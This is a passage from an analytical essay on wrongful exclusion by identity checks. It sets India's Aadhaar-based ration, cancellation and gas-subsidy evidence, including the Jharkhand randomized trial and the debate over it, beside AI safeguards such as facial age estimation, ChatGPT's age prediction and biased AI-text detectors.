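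The failure rates also omit people who never reach the scanner because their card was cancelled, their number was not linked, the machine at the local shop was broken, or they gave up after failing the month before. Nor does a monthly rate show whether the same households fail each time. If 2% of households fail each month at random, about 22% will miss at least one ration in a year. If the same households fail every month, only 2% are affected, but they go without rations all year.

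UIDAI argued in 2018 that failures "do not mean exclusion" because the law obliges every agency to provide another way. According to Scroll.in's *100% Aadhaar authentication is not possible*, Pandey also accepted that authentication could never work for everyone, and said that dealers would serve people who failed authentication and record them in an exception register. The majority of the judges did not investigate whether agencies kept these promises, and treated studies of authentication failure as "disputed questions of fact", as the India Forum recounts. In Jharkhand, Muralidharan and colleagues found no effective manual override.

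In 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the government had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries the checks had refused. The ministry's reply listed the alternatives but mentioned no survey. UIDAI handles about 100 million authentications a day and is preparing for up to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). At the current volume, each percentage point of failure means about a million failed authentications a day, though many of these are retries or have nothing to do with welfare.

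### Removal from a list

Officials can cancel a ration card without a scan. On 27 March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that every ration card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. A missing number could result from a misspelt name or an office delay, but it now made the card invalid. Drèze and colleagues report that officials did not tell cardholders about the cancellations or explain them. That September the state government listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements. The government's own totals for 2017 ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million cancelled cards.

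Muralidharan and colleagues later checked a sample of 3,901 ration cards in ten districts. The state had cancelled 213 of them between 2016 and 2018, and only 26 of those proved to be fake, The Wire reported. The other 187, close to 88%, belonged to real households. The sampling error is around four or five percentage points either way, too small to support the claim that most of the cancelled cards were fake. The survey showed that the households existed, but not that they were poor enough to qualify. Drèze and colleagues think any who didn't qualify were a small minority, since most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility.

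Of the cancelled cards in the sample, 88% belonged to real families, but these wrongful cancellations made up a little under 5% of all the cards in the sample. A government that reported only the second figure could make the exercise look accurate even though most of its cancellations were wrong. Both figures are needed to judge a list-cleaning exercise, and the state published neither.

Other states have used software to decide whom to remove. Telangana started Samagra Vedika, a system that matches records from different databases, in 2016 and later extended it to welfare. According to Rebelo, the lawyer Divij Joshi and the journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav investigated it for more than a year and found that it had wrongly denied subsidised rations to thousands of people. They published their report in January 2024. This kind of matching goes wrong when the software mistakes two people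 for one. For instance, if a labourer shares a name with a car owner in the next town, the system may conclude that the labourer owns a car and is too rich for cheap rice.

Haryana's family database, Parivar Pehchan Patra, recorded some living people as dead, which ended their pensions, disability benefits or widows' allowances overnight. Officials treated these false records as ordinary clerical errors. Sambhav and Joshi filed close to a hundred requests under India's right-to-information law to trace the problem. Their early requests returned the names of hundreds of thousands of rejected beneficiaries, far more than they could visit, so they concentrated on names that also appeared in local news reports or court petitions. These cases prove that the errors happened but can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people who reached a journalist or a lawyer aren't a random sample. Officials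 also refused to give Sambhav the source code, which a private start-up had written, citing intellectual property.

Deleting someone from the list leaves even less trace than a failed scan, because the person makes no request and there is no refused transaction to count. The smaller list also looks like money saved. Banerjee notes that economists dispute official savings figures for this reason, and that no independent study has cleanly separated fake beneficiaries from genuine ones who dropped out.

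A person deleted from one government database sometimes keeps other benefits only because the databases don't agree. Kuruva and Buddha describe Rama Rao, an Adivasi worker in Andhra Pradesh whom officials had marked "dead" in the rural employment database after deleting his job card. He kept collecting his rations in person every month because the ration database still listed him as alive. If the state had linked the two databases, as governments that build shared infrastructure usually want to, he might have lost his rations as well as his work.

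AI safeguards can refuse people in either way. An adult who shows a document to the chatbot's age check and fails is like the customer at the counter. If the company instead ran software over all 100 million accounts one night and restricted those it judged to belong to children, any adults it misjudged would be in Rama Rao's position. The company's records would show only that it had protected more children.

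### The disputed deaths in Jharkhand

Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl from Simdega district in Jharkhand, died on 28 September 2017. Activists and neighbours said that her family had no rice and that she had been asking for some before she died. The government blamed malaria. But The Wire reports that the state's food minister confirmed officials had cancelled the family's ration card because the family had not linked it to Aadhaar. It describes her death as the first in a series of alleged starvation deaths in the state.

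Both sides accept that the family lost its card, so the dispute is about what killed her. The two explanations are compatible, since hunger makes a child less able to survive an infection. Critics often leave the dispute out, as The India Forum does when it writes simply that she died of starvation after an "Aadhaar-related failure". It is safer to say that the state wrongly took food from a poor family, and that a child in that family then died in circumstances where food may well have mattered. Her case is one of cancellation that began with a missing link in a database, so a better fingerprint scanner would not have helped.

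We can't calculate a rate from these deaths. People heard of Santoshi Kumari because neighbours and activists spoke up, but a death that an official records as malaria or old age in a village without activists will not be on any list. Some people on such lists may also have died of illnesses that grain would not have prevented.

### Cooking gas and voter cards in late 2026

Since 1 October 2026, Indian households have needed a biometric Aadhaar check to buy cooking gas at the subsidised price. The petroleum ministry wants to use the check to remove duplicate connections and keep household cylinders out of restaurants and factories, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). Customers can authenticate through a delivery worker's phone, at a distributor's showroom or in the gas company's app.

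The gas rule is milder than the ration check because customers authenticate once instead of at every purchase, and someone who hasn't done so can still buy gas at the market price. But with a single check, nobody has a routine reason to look again at a customer who failed it.

Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) reports that 89.9% of the country's 274.3 million household gas customers had authenticated by 19 September. About 27.7 million had not. Some of those will be duplicate connections, which the rule exists to remove, and some will be people who can't complete authentication or never heard about it. IANS describes the customers who will pay the market price as those who "do not wish" to authenticate, and they have to register that preference. If the system records everyone who hasn't authenticated as unwilling, a woman who fails because her fingerprints are worn will be recorded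 as having chosen to give up her subsidy. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains after the change.

On 30 October, the minister for village councils, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, told a workshop in Delhi that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes. He argued that anyone could get an Aadhaar card within five minutes, so the government should identify beneficiaries by their biometrics and voter card number. After a backlash, he said on 6 November that the voter card would be added to Aadhaar. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) found no formal order as of 16 November, and it remained unclear which benefits he meant.

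Singh's proposal would make benefits depend on the voter roll as well as a fingerprint match. India's election authorities have been revising the rolls and have removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people, according to Governance Now. Some removals are surely correct, since people die and move away. But a woman whose fingerprint matches could still lose her pension because an election official removed her from a roll that has nothing to do with poverty. Voter cards are also only for adult citizens, whereas Aadhaar covers every resident, including children.

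In a letter of 12 November, which appears in The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (2026), the civil society group Citizens for Fraternity Forum asked the minister to promise that no eligible citizen would lose benefits because they lacked a voter card, a place on the voter roll or a working fingerprint. The group also asked for other ways to prove identity, especially for older people, disabled people and migrants.

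## What the Jharkhand ration trial found

Before ration shops in Jharkhand began checking fingerprints, some families already went without grain because a dealer cheated them or they were away working. Failure rates and lists of cancelled cards don't show which families the check turned away and which were already missing out. Finding out requires comparing similar places with and without the check at the same time. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar arranged such a comparison with the state government, and Banerjee calls their study the only one to directly evaluate Aadhaar's own biometric authentication. They circulated it as a working paper in 2020 and published it in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in March 2025.

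The researchers studied a fingerprint check and a second reform, begun in July 2017, that deducted undistributed grain from each shop's next delivery. They call the second reform reconciliation. The fingerprint check alone hurt some families and saved no grain. Reconciliation reduced leakage for a few months, but it took food from far more people.

### How the comparison worked

Muralidharan and colleagues worked with state officials to randomize the order in which 132 sub-districts in ten districts introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops. Shops in 87 early areas began the checks around August 2016, while customers in 45 late areas kept using paper cards until May 2017. Because the order was random, the two groups should have had similar dealers, roads and levels of poverty, so a clear difference between them in early 2017 could be attributed to the checks.

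The sample represents 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households, across 17 of the state's 24 districts. Interviewers followed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries, and Muralidharan and colleagues matched their answers to government records of grain sent out. They needed both sources because leakage, as they measure it, is the difference between the grain the government sent and the grain beneficiaries reported receiving. They argue in Ideas for India that a government that looks only at its own deliveries sees a saving whenever it sends less grain, even if families simply eat less. Interviews with families alone would reveal their loss but not any saving to the government.

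Jharkhand's ration system had already improved substantially. In a critique of the study, also in Ideas for India, the economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi note that national surveys put leakage in the state at 80–85% between 2001–02 and 2007–08. By early 2017, before any fingerprint check, it had dropped to about 20% in the late areas. They credit measures such as computerised records, social audits, wider coverage and better public knowledge of what each family was owed, most of which also reduced exclusion.

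At most 3% of ration cards were fake, so there was little identity fraud left to catch with fingerprint checks. Much of the remaining theft was *katauti*, in which dealers keep back a few kilograms from each ration. Both groups of economists agree that the checks do little to prevent it.

Drèze and colleagues also complain that the paper gives no leakage figures from before the trial, so readers can't check that early and late areas started with similar leakage. Random ordering makes a large gap unlikely but doesn't rule one out. Muralidharan and colleagues did not address this point in their reply.

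### The fingerprint check on its own

Average leakage did not change. Households' cost of collecting rations, in time and money, rose by 17%, largely because people made more trips that ended without grain. The share of beneficiaries who received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points. Applied to all 15.1 million people, that would mean about 360,000 lost grain they would have received under the paper system.

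These losses fell mainly on households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the check began. The effect on them was therefore larger than the 2.4-point average, and the effect on other households was smaller. A regulator who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the losses were small and evenly spread.

Leakage could hardly have fallen at this stage. The government kept sending every shop enough grain for all its registered customers, so leakage could fall only if families received more. When the machine wrongly rejected a family, the family's grain stayed with the dealer and added to measured leakage, because it had left the warehouse without reaching a household.

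A weak network was probably not the main cause. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that the check did more harm where data connections were worse, or where shops had to work online instead of offline. This evidence is weaker than the main result because comparisons between subgroups of shops can easily miss a modest effect. An earlier article in The Wire suggests why the network mattered little. The offline machines worked much as the old paper register had, except that people without Aadhaar could no longer get rations. A better signal doesn't help a family whose Aadhaar number is missing from the database.

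### The 2017 survey

Drèze, Khera, Somanchi and Nazar Khalid had reached much the same conclusion in *Pain without Gain?*, a December 2017 article. That June, they had surveyed 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts of Jharkhand. They concluded that the check had done little to reduce leakage, partly because few people had been impersonating cardholders, and that it had shut people out, especially widows, older people and manual workers. Most households reported receiving the same quantity as before, according to The Wire, and dealers kept taking their cuts.

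Business Standard's *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints*, which reported early results that August, described some of the people affected. Lusiya Kullu and her husband, in Simdega, had given the dealer photocopies of their Aadhaar cards several times, but nobody had linked the numbers, and the couple had received no rations since March. Ashit Kumar Nag, a hawker, lost a day's wage each time he went to the shop and often had to go three times for one month's grain because the connection failed. Another woman could not use the one-time password meant to override a failed scan because the only phone belonged to someone else.

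These cases fit the trial's averages. The Kullus were unlinked, like the households that lost most, and Nag's extra trips are the kind of cost that rose by 17%.

The survey found exclusion as high as 20% in areas using biometric checks, while the trial found an increase of 2.4 percentage points. The figures differ partly because the survey measured how many families were going without at one moment, while the trial measured how many more went without than under the paper system. They also cover different places and dates. The 20% is closer to what a visitor would have seen in a badly affected village, but the trial is the better guide to how much of the hardship the check caused, because it has a comparison group.

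The two research teams no longer disagree about the effects of authentication alone. Drèze and colleagues call the trial an impressive study that confirms and extends their own. Muralidharan and colleagues write that leakage did not fall and beneficiaries were no better off, and they accept that this matches the "pain without gain" finding.

### What reconciliation did

By the end of June 2017, the machines' records showed that the average dealer in the early areas had more than 77 quintals of uncollected grain (a quintal is 100 kilograms). On paper, that was a full month's supply. A typical shop served about 300 ration cards and needed 75 quintals a month, assuming five people per card and five kilograms per person.

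Officials decided to make dealers use up the grain they had on record. If the records showed that a dealer held a month's supply, the government sent him nothing for the next month and told him to hand out his stock. But many dealers no longer had the grain. They had sold it or otherwise disposed of it during the months when nobody was checking, and some may have let it spoil. Some dealers truthfully told customers that no grain had come. In Latehar district, two of the economists met villagers who couldn't understand why everyone had lost a month's rations.

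The cut was deeper in the early areas, where the unexplained stock had been building up for longer.

| | Late areas | Early areas |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the fingerprint check began | 2 months | 11 months |
| Fall in grain sent to shops | 19% | 37% |
| Share of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 22% | 34% |

Muralidharan and colleagues count the rest of the fall as reduced leakage. In the early areas, an extra 1.6 million people received nothing in the first month, or 13% of beneficiaries according to Drèze and colleagues. Dealers and cardholders complained, and officials granted repeated exemptions. The state abandoned reconciliation within four months, then brought it back in August 2018, after the study's data ended.

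The digital records did not protect customers from any of this. Some overstated what customers took home, and others showed sales to cardholders who told interviewers they had received nothing. Drèze and colleagues also report that some dealers scanned fingers on one day and gave out grain on another, or told a woman that her scan had failed when it had passed. An auditor with only the machine's log would have counted many of these people as served.

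The estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost their rations at some point covers both reforms. If all of them were among the 15.1 million people the sample represents, that is 10 to 13%. The estimate counts a family that missed one month the same as one that missed six, so it measures how many people the reforms affected, not how much food they lost. The same researchers gave a figure of more than two million in 2020, and the published figure is lower but of the same order.

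AI checks could go through the same two stages. California's age signal starts six months before chatbot companies have to act on it. A study of the signal in those months would probably find little harm, just as authentication did little harm on average in Jharkhand. Far more people there lost food once the state attached a financial consequence to the records, and California's penalties could have a similar effect on chatbot companies. This comparison is an inference, and the companies have lawyers and engineers that a village grain dealer lacks. Still, a test run without the penalties would miss any such effect.

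### Did leakage really fall?

The state began reconciliation everywhere in the same month, so Muralidharan and colleagues had no randomized comparison for it and looked instead for a sudden break from the earlier trend. Deliveries and leakage had been steady in the first half of 2017, fell abruptly in July, and returned to trend after reconciliation ended. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the same shops sold but the state did not reconcile, showed no such fall. The early areas, which had been chosen at random, also had a larger drop, as one would expect if the recorded stock was causing it.

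Before reconciliation began, the researchers also asked dealers what bribe a ration shop licence would cost in future. Dealers in the early areas expected a price 58,400 rupees (72%) below the late areas' average of 81,200 rupees. A licence is worth a large bribe only if its holder expects to steal, so these dealers seem to have believed that stealing was about to become harder. They may have been wrong, since the state abandoned the policy within months.

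Drèze and colleagues accept that measured leakage fell for a while, but describe the fall as a temporary recovery of grain that had leaked in earlier months. Suppose a shop normally receives 100 sacks a month, of which the dealer gives out 80 and sells 20. In July the government sends only 60, and the dealer gives out 70, using ten sacks he had put aside in the spring. Leakage that month is 60 minus 70, or minus ten sacks. The government has saved 40 sacks, families have lost ten, and measured leakage has fallen by 30. Once the dealer's hoard runs out and full deliveries resume, he could go back to selling 20 sacks a month.

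On this account, the July savings were real but can't be repeated. The later months partly support this. According to Drèze and colleagues, the paper's own estimates for the fourth month show leakage above its earlier trend, while cardholders were still receiving less than before.

The two groups also disagree about which months to report. Beneficiaries bore 34% of the cut in the first month but 49% over all four months. Muralidharan and colleagues prefer the first month as a guide to the longer run because the state followed its own rules most closely then. In later months, many dealers had negative stocks on record, which is impossible and shows that officials were no longer enforcing the policy strictly.

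That is a fair reason to distrust the later months as a test of reconciliation. The first month is a doubtful guide too, because officials called in up to eleven months of missing grain at once, which a settled system would never do. The better figure for what happened to families in Jharkhand in 2017 is 49%. Drèze and colleagues object that a newspaper article and other public summaries in February 2020 relied on the first-month split, and that a later article repeated it after a passage in the paper had been corrected. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that none of their conclusions depends on which figure is used, because both show serious harm and a real fall in leakage.

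There was also an argument about calling the findings experimental. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "experimental evidence", but only the authentication results come from random assignment. Muralidharan and colleagues denied any intent to mislead and agreed that they should have drawn this distinction in their popular articles. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they refer to both "randomized and natural experiments". In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control create the comparison.

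Drèze and colleagues also point out that the trial's original analysis plan did not cover reconciliation. Muralidharan and colleagues added a plan for it in April 2018, well after they had collected the data. Researchers often publish analysis plans in advance so that they can't choose whichever test gives the most striking answer. Muralidharan and colleagues describe their method as specified in advance, which can be true if they wrote the plan before analysing the data, but this gives less assurance than a plan written before the reform.

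In their last article on the subject, also in Ideas for India, Drèze and colleagues set most of this aside. They agree that evidence without random assignment can be just as valuable as randomized evidence, and say they are open to persuasion about the natural experiment. Their main objection is that nobody has shown a lasting fall in leakage.

That objection is correct. According to the 2025 abstract, "corruption fell". It did for a few months in 2017, but the study can't show that the decline lasted.

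### Why Muralidharan and colleagues blame the management

In the published abstract, Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm primarily to "decisions about the way the transition was managed". One of those decisions was to charge dealers for up to eleven months of missing stock. Starting every shop's record at zero would have avoided that shock.

To estimate what reconciliation would have done if shops had started with a clean slate, the researchers separated two ways it could hurt families. The first is the opening balance, the stock that a shop was supposed to hold when the policy began, which is a one-off problem. The second is weaker bargaining power, which would last as long as the policy. A dealer can now tell a customer that unless she signs for a full ration, the shop will get less grain next month, and then give her less than she signed for. But her signature also gives her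 some leverage, because the dealer needs it and has less reason to send her home with nothing.

Because the order of the areas was random, some shops had eleven months of recorded stock and others had two. The researchers compared how these shops' customers fared to estimate how much harm the extra stock did, then extrapolated to a shop with none. They estimate that clean-slate reconciliation would have reduced leakage by less than the real policy did, but still significantly, with no significant harm to beneficiaries.

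Drèze and colleagues call this speculative and question both the data and the method. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that random assignment is a standard source of such estimates, and that nobody has suggested any way the early start could have affected families during reconciliation other than through the stock.

The estimate could also be biased because dealers in the early areas had had nine more months to get used to the machines. If practice had made them better at passing a cut on to customers, the calculation would attribute to recorded stock some harm that came from experience, and so underestimate the harm of starting with no recorded stock. If practice had instead helped families get their cards linked, the calculation would overestimate that harm. Even in the late areas, the typical shop had some recorded stock, so the estimate also extrapolates beyond the conditions most shops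 faced. It is a reasoned forecast and a good reason to start future schemes at zero, but it doesn't show that reconciliation is safe.

Muralidharan and colleagues also criticise Jharkhand's decisions about people whom the machine couldn't serve. They attribute the lack of a working override to the state's aim of saving money. They contrast this with their earlier trial of biometric smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, where officials set out to improve the service and leakage fell without this harm. In a later review of Aadhaar in welfare, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar again recommend safeguarding against exclusion and putting beneficiaries' experience before savings.

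Drèze and colleagues interpret the same contrast differently. They think smartcards could supply the complete sales records that reconciliation needs, and do so more simply and reliably than live fingerprint matching. Muralidharan and colleagues concede that reconciliation doesn't require real-time online authentication and is therefore a poor reason to accept the costs and risks. But they think other uses do require it, such as letting migrant workers collect rations outside their home villages or letting families choose cash instead of grain. Drèze and colleagues expect such schemes to repeat the chaos on a larger scale.

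### Questions the trial leaves open

Nobody in this exchange has data on reconciliation after August 2018. Drèze and colleagues allow that it may finally have achieved something. Muralidharan and colleagues say it is partly unknowable whether things got better or worse without continued monitoring of beneficiaries, which they call for. Other critics had told them that their study overstates the harm because it took place during a difficult start in the state. That could be right for households whose cards officials later linked, but a widow with worn fingerprints would still have the same problem after staff gained experience.

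The trial also can't show what a different government would have done. If poor management caused the harm, the remedy is better management, and the technology may be worth keeping. Drèze and colleagues doubt that Jharkhand's government would treat its poorest citizens more carefully next time. They think the right advice depends on who is asking. An adviser to the state may recommend new uses of the check on condition that officials take more care, while someone advising the families may tell them to oppose it, even if both accept all the paper's figures.

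Drèze returned to the episode in March 2022 in *On the Perils of Embedded Experiments*, published by Developing Economics, as an example of researchers embellishing trial findings as they are turned into policy. He was worried about "embedded" experiments, which researchers run from inside a government programme. Without the state's cooperation, though, the trial would have had no random order, and no one would know how many families the check had turned away.

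Muralidharan and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as a fixed trade-off between theft and exclusion. The 2.4-point estimate comes from one state, with its own share of unlinked cards and an override that didn't work. The trial can help designers elsewhere decide which groups to look at and when to measure, but they have to make new estimates for each system.

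## Whom AI safeguard checks wrongly flag

Researchers have measured some AI checks well and others hardly at all. The best evidence is on software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, because a US government laboratory tests it on millions of pictures. Tests of AI-text detectors have produced conflicting results. OpenAI gives no error rate for the age prediction it has run on ChatGPT accounts since January 2026.

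### Guessing age from a face

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of age-estimation software on about eleven million photographs that US officials had taken for visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration interviews. The tests were done for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps adding algorithms to the evaluation. The August 2025 edition compares 33.

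Age-estimation software is usually off by a few years, so it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A service that must keep out under-18s therefore sets a higher "challenge age", commonly 25. Anyone the software judges younger than that has to prove their age another way. NIST calls an adult flagged this way a "false negative".

When the challenge age was 25, the algorithms sent between 3.6% and 14.4% of adults aged 18 to 71 to a second check, with every age weighted equally. Most of these adults were sent because of the challenge age rather than software errors. Even a perfect estimator would send 13%, because the ages 18 to 24 make up seven of the 54 ages. An algorithm that sends far fewer is overestimating young adults' ages, and it tends to overestimate children's ages too.

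| Algorithm | Adults sent to a second check | 17-year-olds who pass without one |
|---|---|---|
| Viante | 3.6% | 37.3% |
| Yoti (third version) | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| Regula | 12.6% | 2.4% |
| Youverse | 14.4% | 9.6% |

Viante's software wrongly flags few adults, but it passes more than a third of 17-year-olds. Youverse's makes both errors more often than Regula's, so a service that switched from Youverse to Regula would reduce both.

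An adult suffers an exclusion error only if she also fails the second check. Out of 1,000 adults, Regula's software would send 126 to that check. If one in twenty of them (an invented figure) had no way to complete it, six would lose access, nearly all of them in their late teens or twenties. More adults would lose access to a chatbot whose users are younger than NIST's even spread of ages.

Age estimation software seems to wrongly flag men more often than women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the May 2026 edition an algorithm from the company Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. Both rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded. The article doesn't give the challenge age, so they can't be compared with the table above. But the gap fits the earlier results for children. Thirty of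 the 33 algorithms passed more girls than boys aged 14 to 17, and Yoti's first version passed 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys. This pattern would occur if the software tends to judge female faces to be older than male faces of the same age.

The ethnic groups that lose access are harder to identify. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and its summary tables show which 17-year-olds passed the age check. One algorithm from the Czech Technical University passed 27% of 17-year-old males born in West Africa and 3% of those born in Eastern Europe. If the software overestimates the ages of West African people, West African adults will face fewer second checks than other adults. If its estimates for them are only less precise, they may face more. A regulator concerned about exclusion needs the rates for adults.

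Whether trying again helps depends on the kind of error, as it did with fingerprints. NIST tested age-estimation software on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. All six algorithms in the first edition consistently overestimated his age, often by about five years. NIST also ran the software on a 60-second video of one of its researchers. The estimates varied even while he sat still, and more so when he smiled or frowned. A second photograph can fix that kind of random variation, but it won't do much for an adult who looks young.

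These tests used stored photographs, mostly taken in offices, and left out live sessions in which someone can adjust the phone and try again. Picture quality affects accuracy a good deal. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's third version was wrong by an average of 2.4 years on police mugshots and 4.3 years on webcam pictures from the border. A user with a cheap phone in a dark room may get worse results than those in the table.

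### Australia since December 2025

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. According to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and over 300,000 more by early March. One child may have had several of these accounts. Meta (2026) reports that by 30 June it had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts "that we assessed as belonging to" people under 16. This total includes any accounts whose owners Meta wrongly assessed as under 16.

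eSafety gives no figure for people aged 16 or over who lost accounts by mistake. It received some complaints about this and concluded that the problem did not appear to be widespread on any platform. That may well be right, but one reason is that platforms checked so few people. eSafety surveyed 898 parents in January and February 2026, and among those whose child still had an account, 66.8% said a platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. In July, The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* reported that testers had opened 50 accounts across nine of the ten platforms, giving their age as 16. None of the platforms asked for proof. A check that hardly anyone takes will wrongly refuse hardly anyone.

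Users aged 16 and 17 are most at risk of being wrongly flagged as under 16. The report on the government's trial of the technology, run before the law took effect, described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, according to Biometric Update. Everyone aged 16 or 17 falls inside it. Snapchat said that wrongly flagged users could appeal with a bank card check or government ID such as a passport or driver's licence, as Michael West Media's *Age-check fears mount ahead of child social media ban* reported. But a 16-year-old is less likely than a 30-year-old to have any of these, and so is less able to correct an error.

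Making it easier to correct wrongful blocks also lets in some children under 16. At least one platform invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered it incorrectly, telling eSafety that it wanted to avoid blocking people who really were 16. eSafety objected that many 14- and 15-year-olds would try a face scan and that some would pass. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although the recommended maximum is five. Extra attempts help a 17-year-old who was wrongly rejected, but they help a 15-year-old in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 15-year-old has a 20% chance of passing each time and that the attempts are independent. He would have a 67% chance of getting in with five attempts and an 89% chance with ten.

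Commentators have also disputed whether the software is equally accurate across ethnic groups. The trial's final report found "no significant evidence" of systematic disparity in error rates across skin tone groups. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis of the trial's data that found age estimation less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Both findings can be true, because people with similar skin tones can have very different faces. NIST chose not to group faces by skin tone partly because age software also responds to features such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

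The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, goes further in its re-analysis, arguing that none of the systems in the trial met real-world requirements and that the trial had no evidence about disabled people. It also says that one recommended system would treat over 40% of 10-year-olds as being over 16. That last claim is about under-age users getting through, but a system that misjudges 10-year-olds so badly is unlikely to be precise about 17-year-olds. The trial's own volume on age estimation, the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, concludes that the technology works in Australia with no substantial technological limitations, though it warns that estimates may be unsuitable where the law needs definite proof of age.

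Australia's regulator at least treats wrongful blocking as a fault. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists removing or blocking "substantial numbers" of users the ban doesn't cover among the practices that fall short of the regulator's guidance, but gives no figure for "substantial".

### People without the right document

Most second checks use an identity document. York and Lalwani (2026) argue in *When No ID Means No Internet* that the usual debate about privacy and child safety leaves out people who can't verify their age at all. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. About half were children, whom an adults-only check would refuse anyway.

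Rich countries have a smaller version of the problem. The University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement estimated from a 2023 survey that nearly 21 million American citizens of voting age had no current driver's licence and about 2.6 million had no government photo identification of any kind. Black citizens were more than three times as likely as white citizens to lack a licence.

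Having an identity document isn't always enough to pass an age check. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (late November 2026 version), Persona, the private firm that verifies ages for ChatGPT, accepts only valid, readable, government-issued documents that show the holder's full name, date of birth and a clear photograph. This rules out expired passports and birth certificates without photographs. Persona also compares the photograph with a live selfie, so someone whose appearance has changed since the document was issued could fail.

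### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI runs ChatGPT's age check itself, and the check doesn't depend on a national identity scheme. But it resembles the hypothetical age check on 100 million accounts more closely than anything else in operation, because software judges account holders in bulk and some adults learn of the judgment only afterwards.

The software starts with signals from the account. When OpenAI introduced the system in January 2026, it listed the age of the account, the times of day the person is usually active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. The November help page also lists the general topics a person talks about. If the software is unsure, it treats the user as a teenager. An adult who gave their true date of birth at sign-up can still be flagged.

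OpenAI then moves the account into a restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays open, and the user can still ask questions and create things. The restricted version limits some features and may reduce graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards. If a changed prediction moves someone out of the adult version, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. That is better notice than most Jharkhand families got when the state cancelled their ration cards.

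The user can then verify her age through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or, as in Italy, both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

Not everyone can take this last step. The help page says that the availability of verification "varies by account", and that a fault in the mobile app shows some people a "Verify age" option that doesn't work for them. Adults can verify at any time if a changed prediction moved them into the teen version, but others have to check whether their account has the option. This seems to leave a gap for an adult who started in the teen version, for instance because she mistyped her birth year. The settings page doesn't let her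 edit her date of birth. She can email OpenAI, but the page gives no deadline for a reply.

The page admits that prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it misjudges one adult in a thousand or one in ten. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been put in the teen version, and quoted Reddit users who resented having to hand over a selfie. These complaints show that errors happen, but not how often. TechRadar also suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics might trigger the flag. If so, some adults would be more likely to be misjudged than others, such as a secondary school teacher who plans lessons late at night.

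Persona's error rate can't be read directly from NIST's August 2025 results, because Persona isn't listed there under its own name. The Australian trial rated Persona's age estimation at level 8 on a technology readiness scale that runs to 9, but that rating describes how mature a product is for use and gives little information about how many adults it misjudges.

An adult who fails the selfie check because she looks young, and who has no document, will stay in the teen version for as long as the age prediction stands. Some adults who could verify their age will refuse to for privacy reasons. OpenAI can count both groups as having chosen not to prove their age, much as India's gas companies may record a customer with worn fingerprints as unwilling to authenticate.

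### Detectors of AI-written text and deepfakes

Some rules, such as India's labelling rules for synthetic media, rely on software to tell whether a person or a machine made something. Schools and universities have also used AI-text detectors to catch cheating.

The best-known evidence of bias in these detectors is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made few mistakes with the American essays, but on average they labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

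Many detectors measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, so their writing looks predictable too. When Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 12%.

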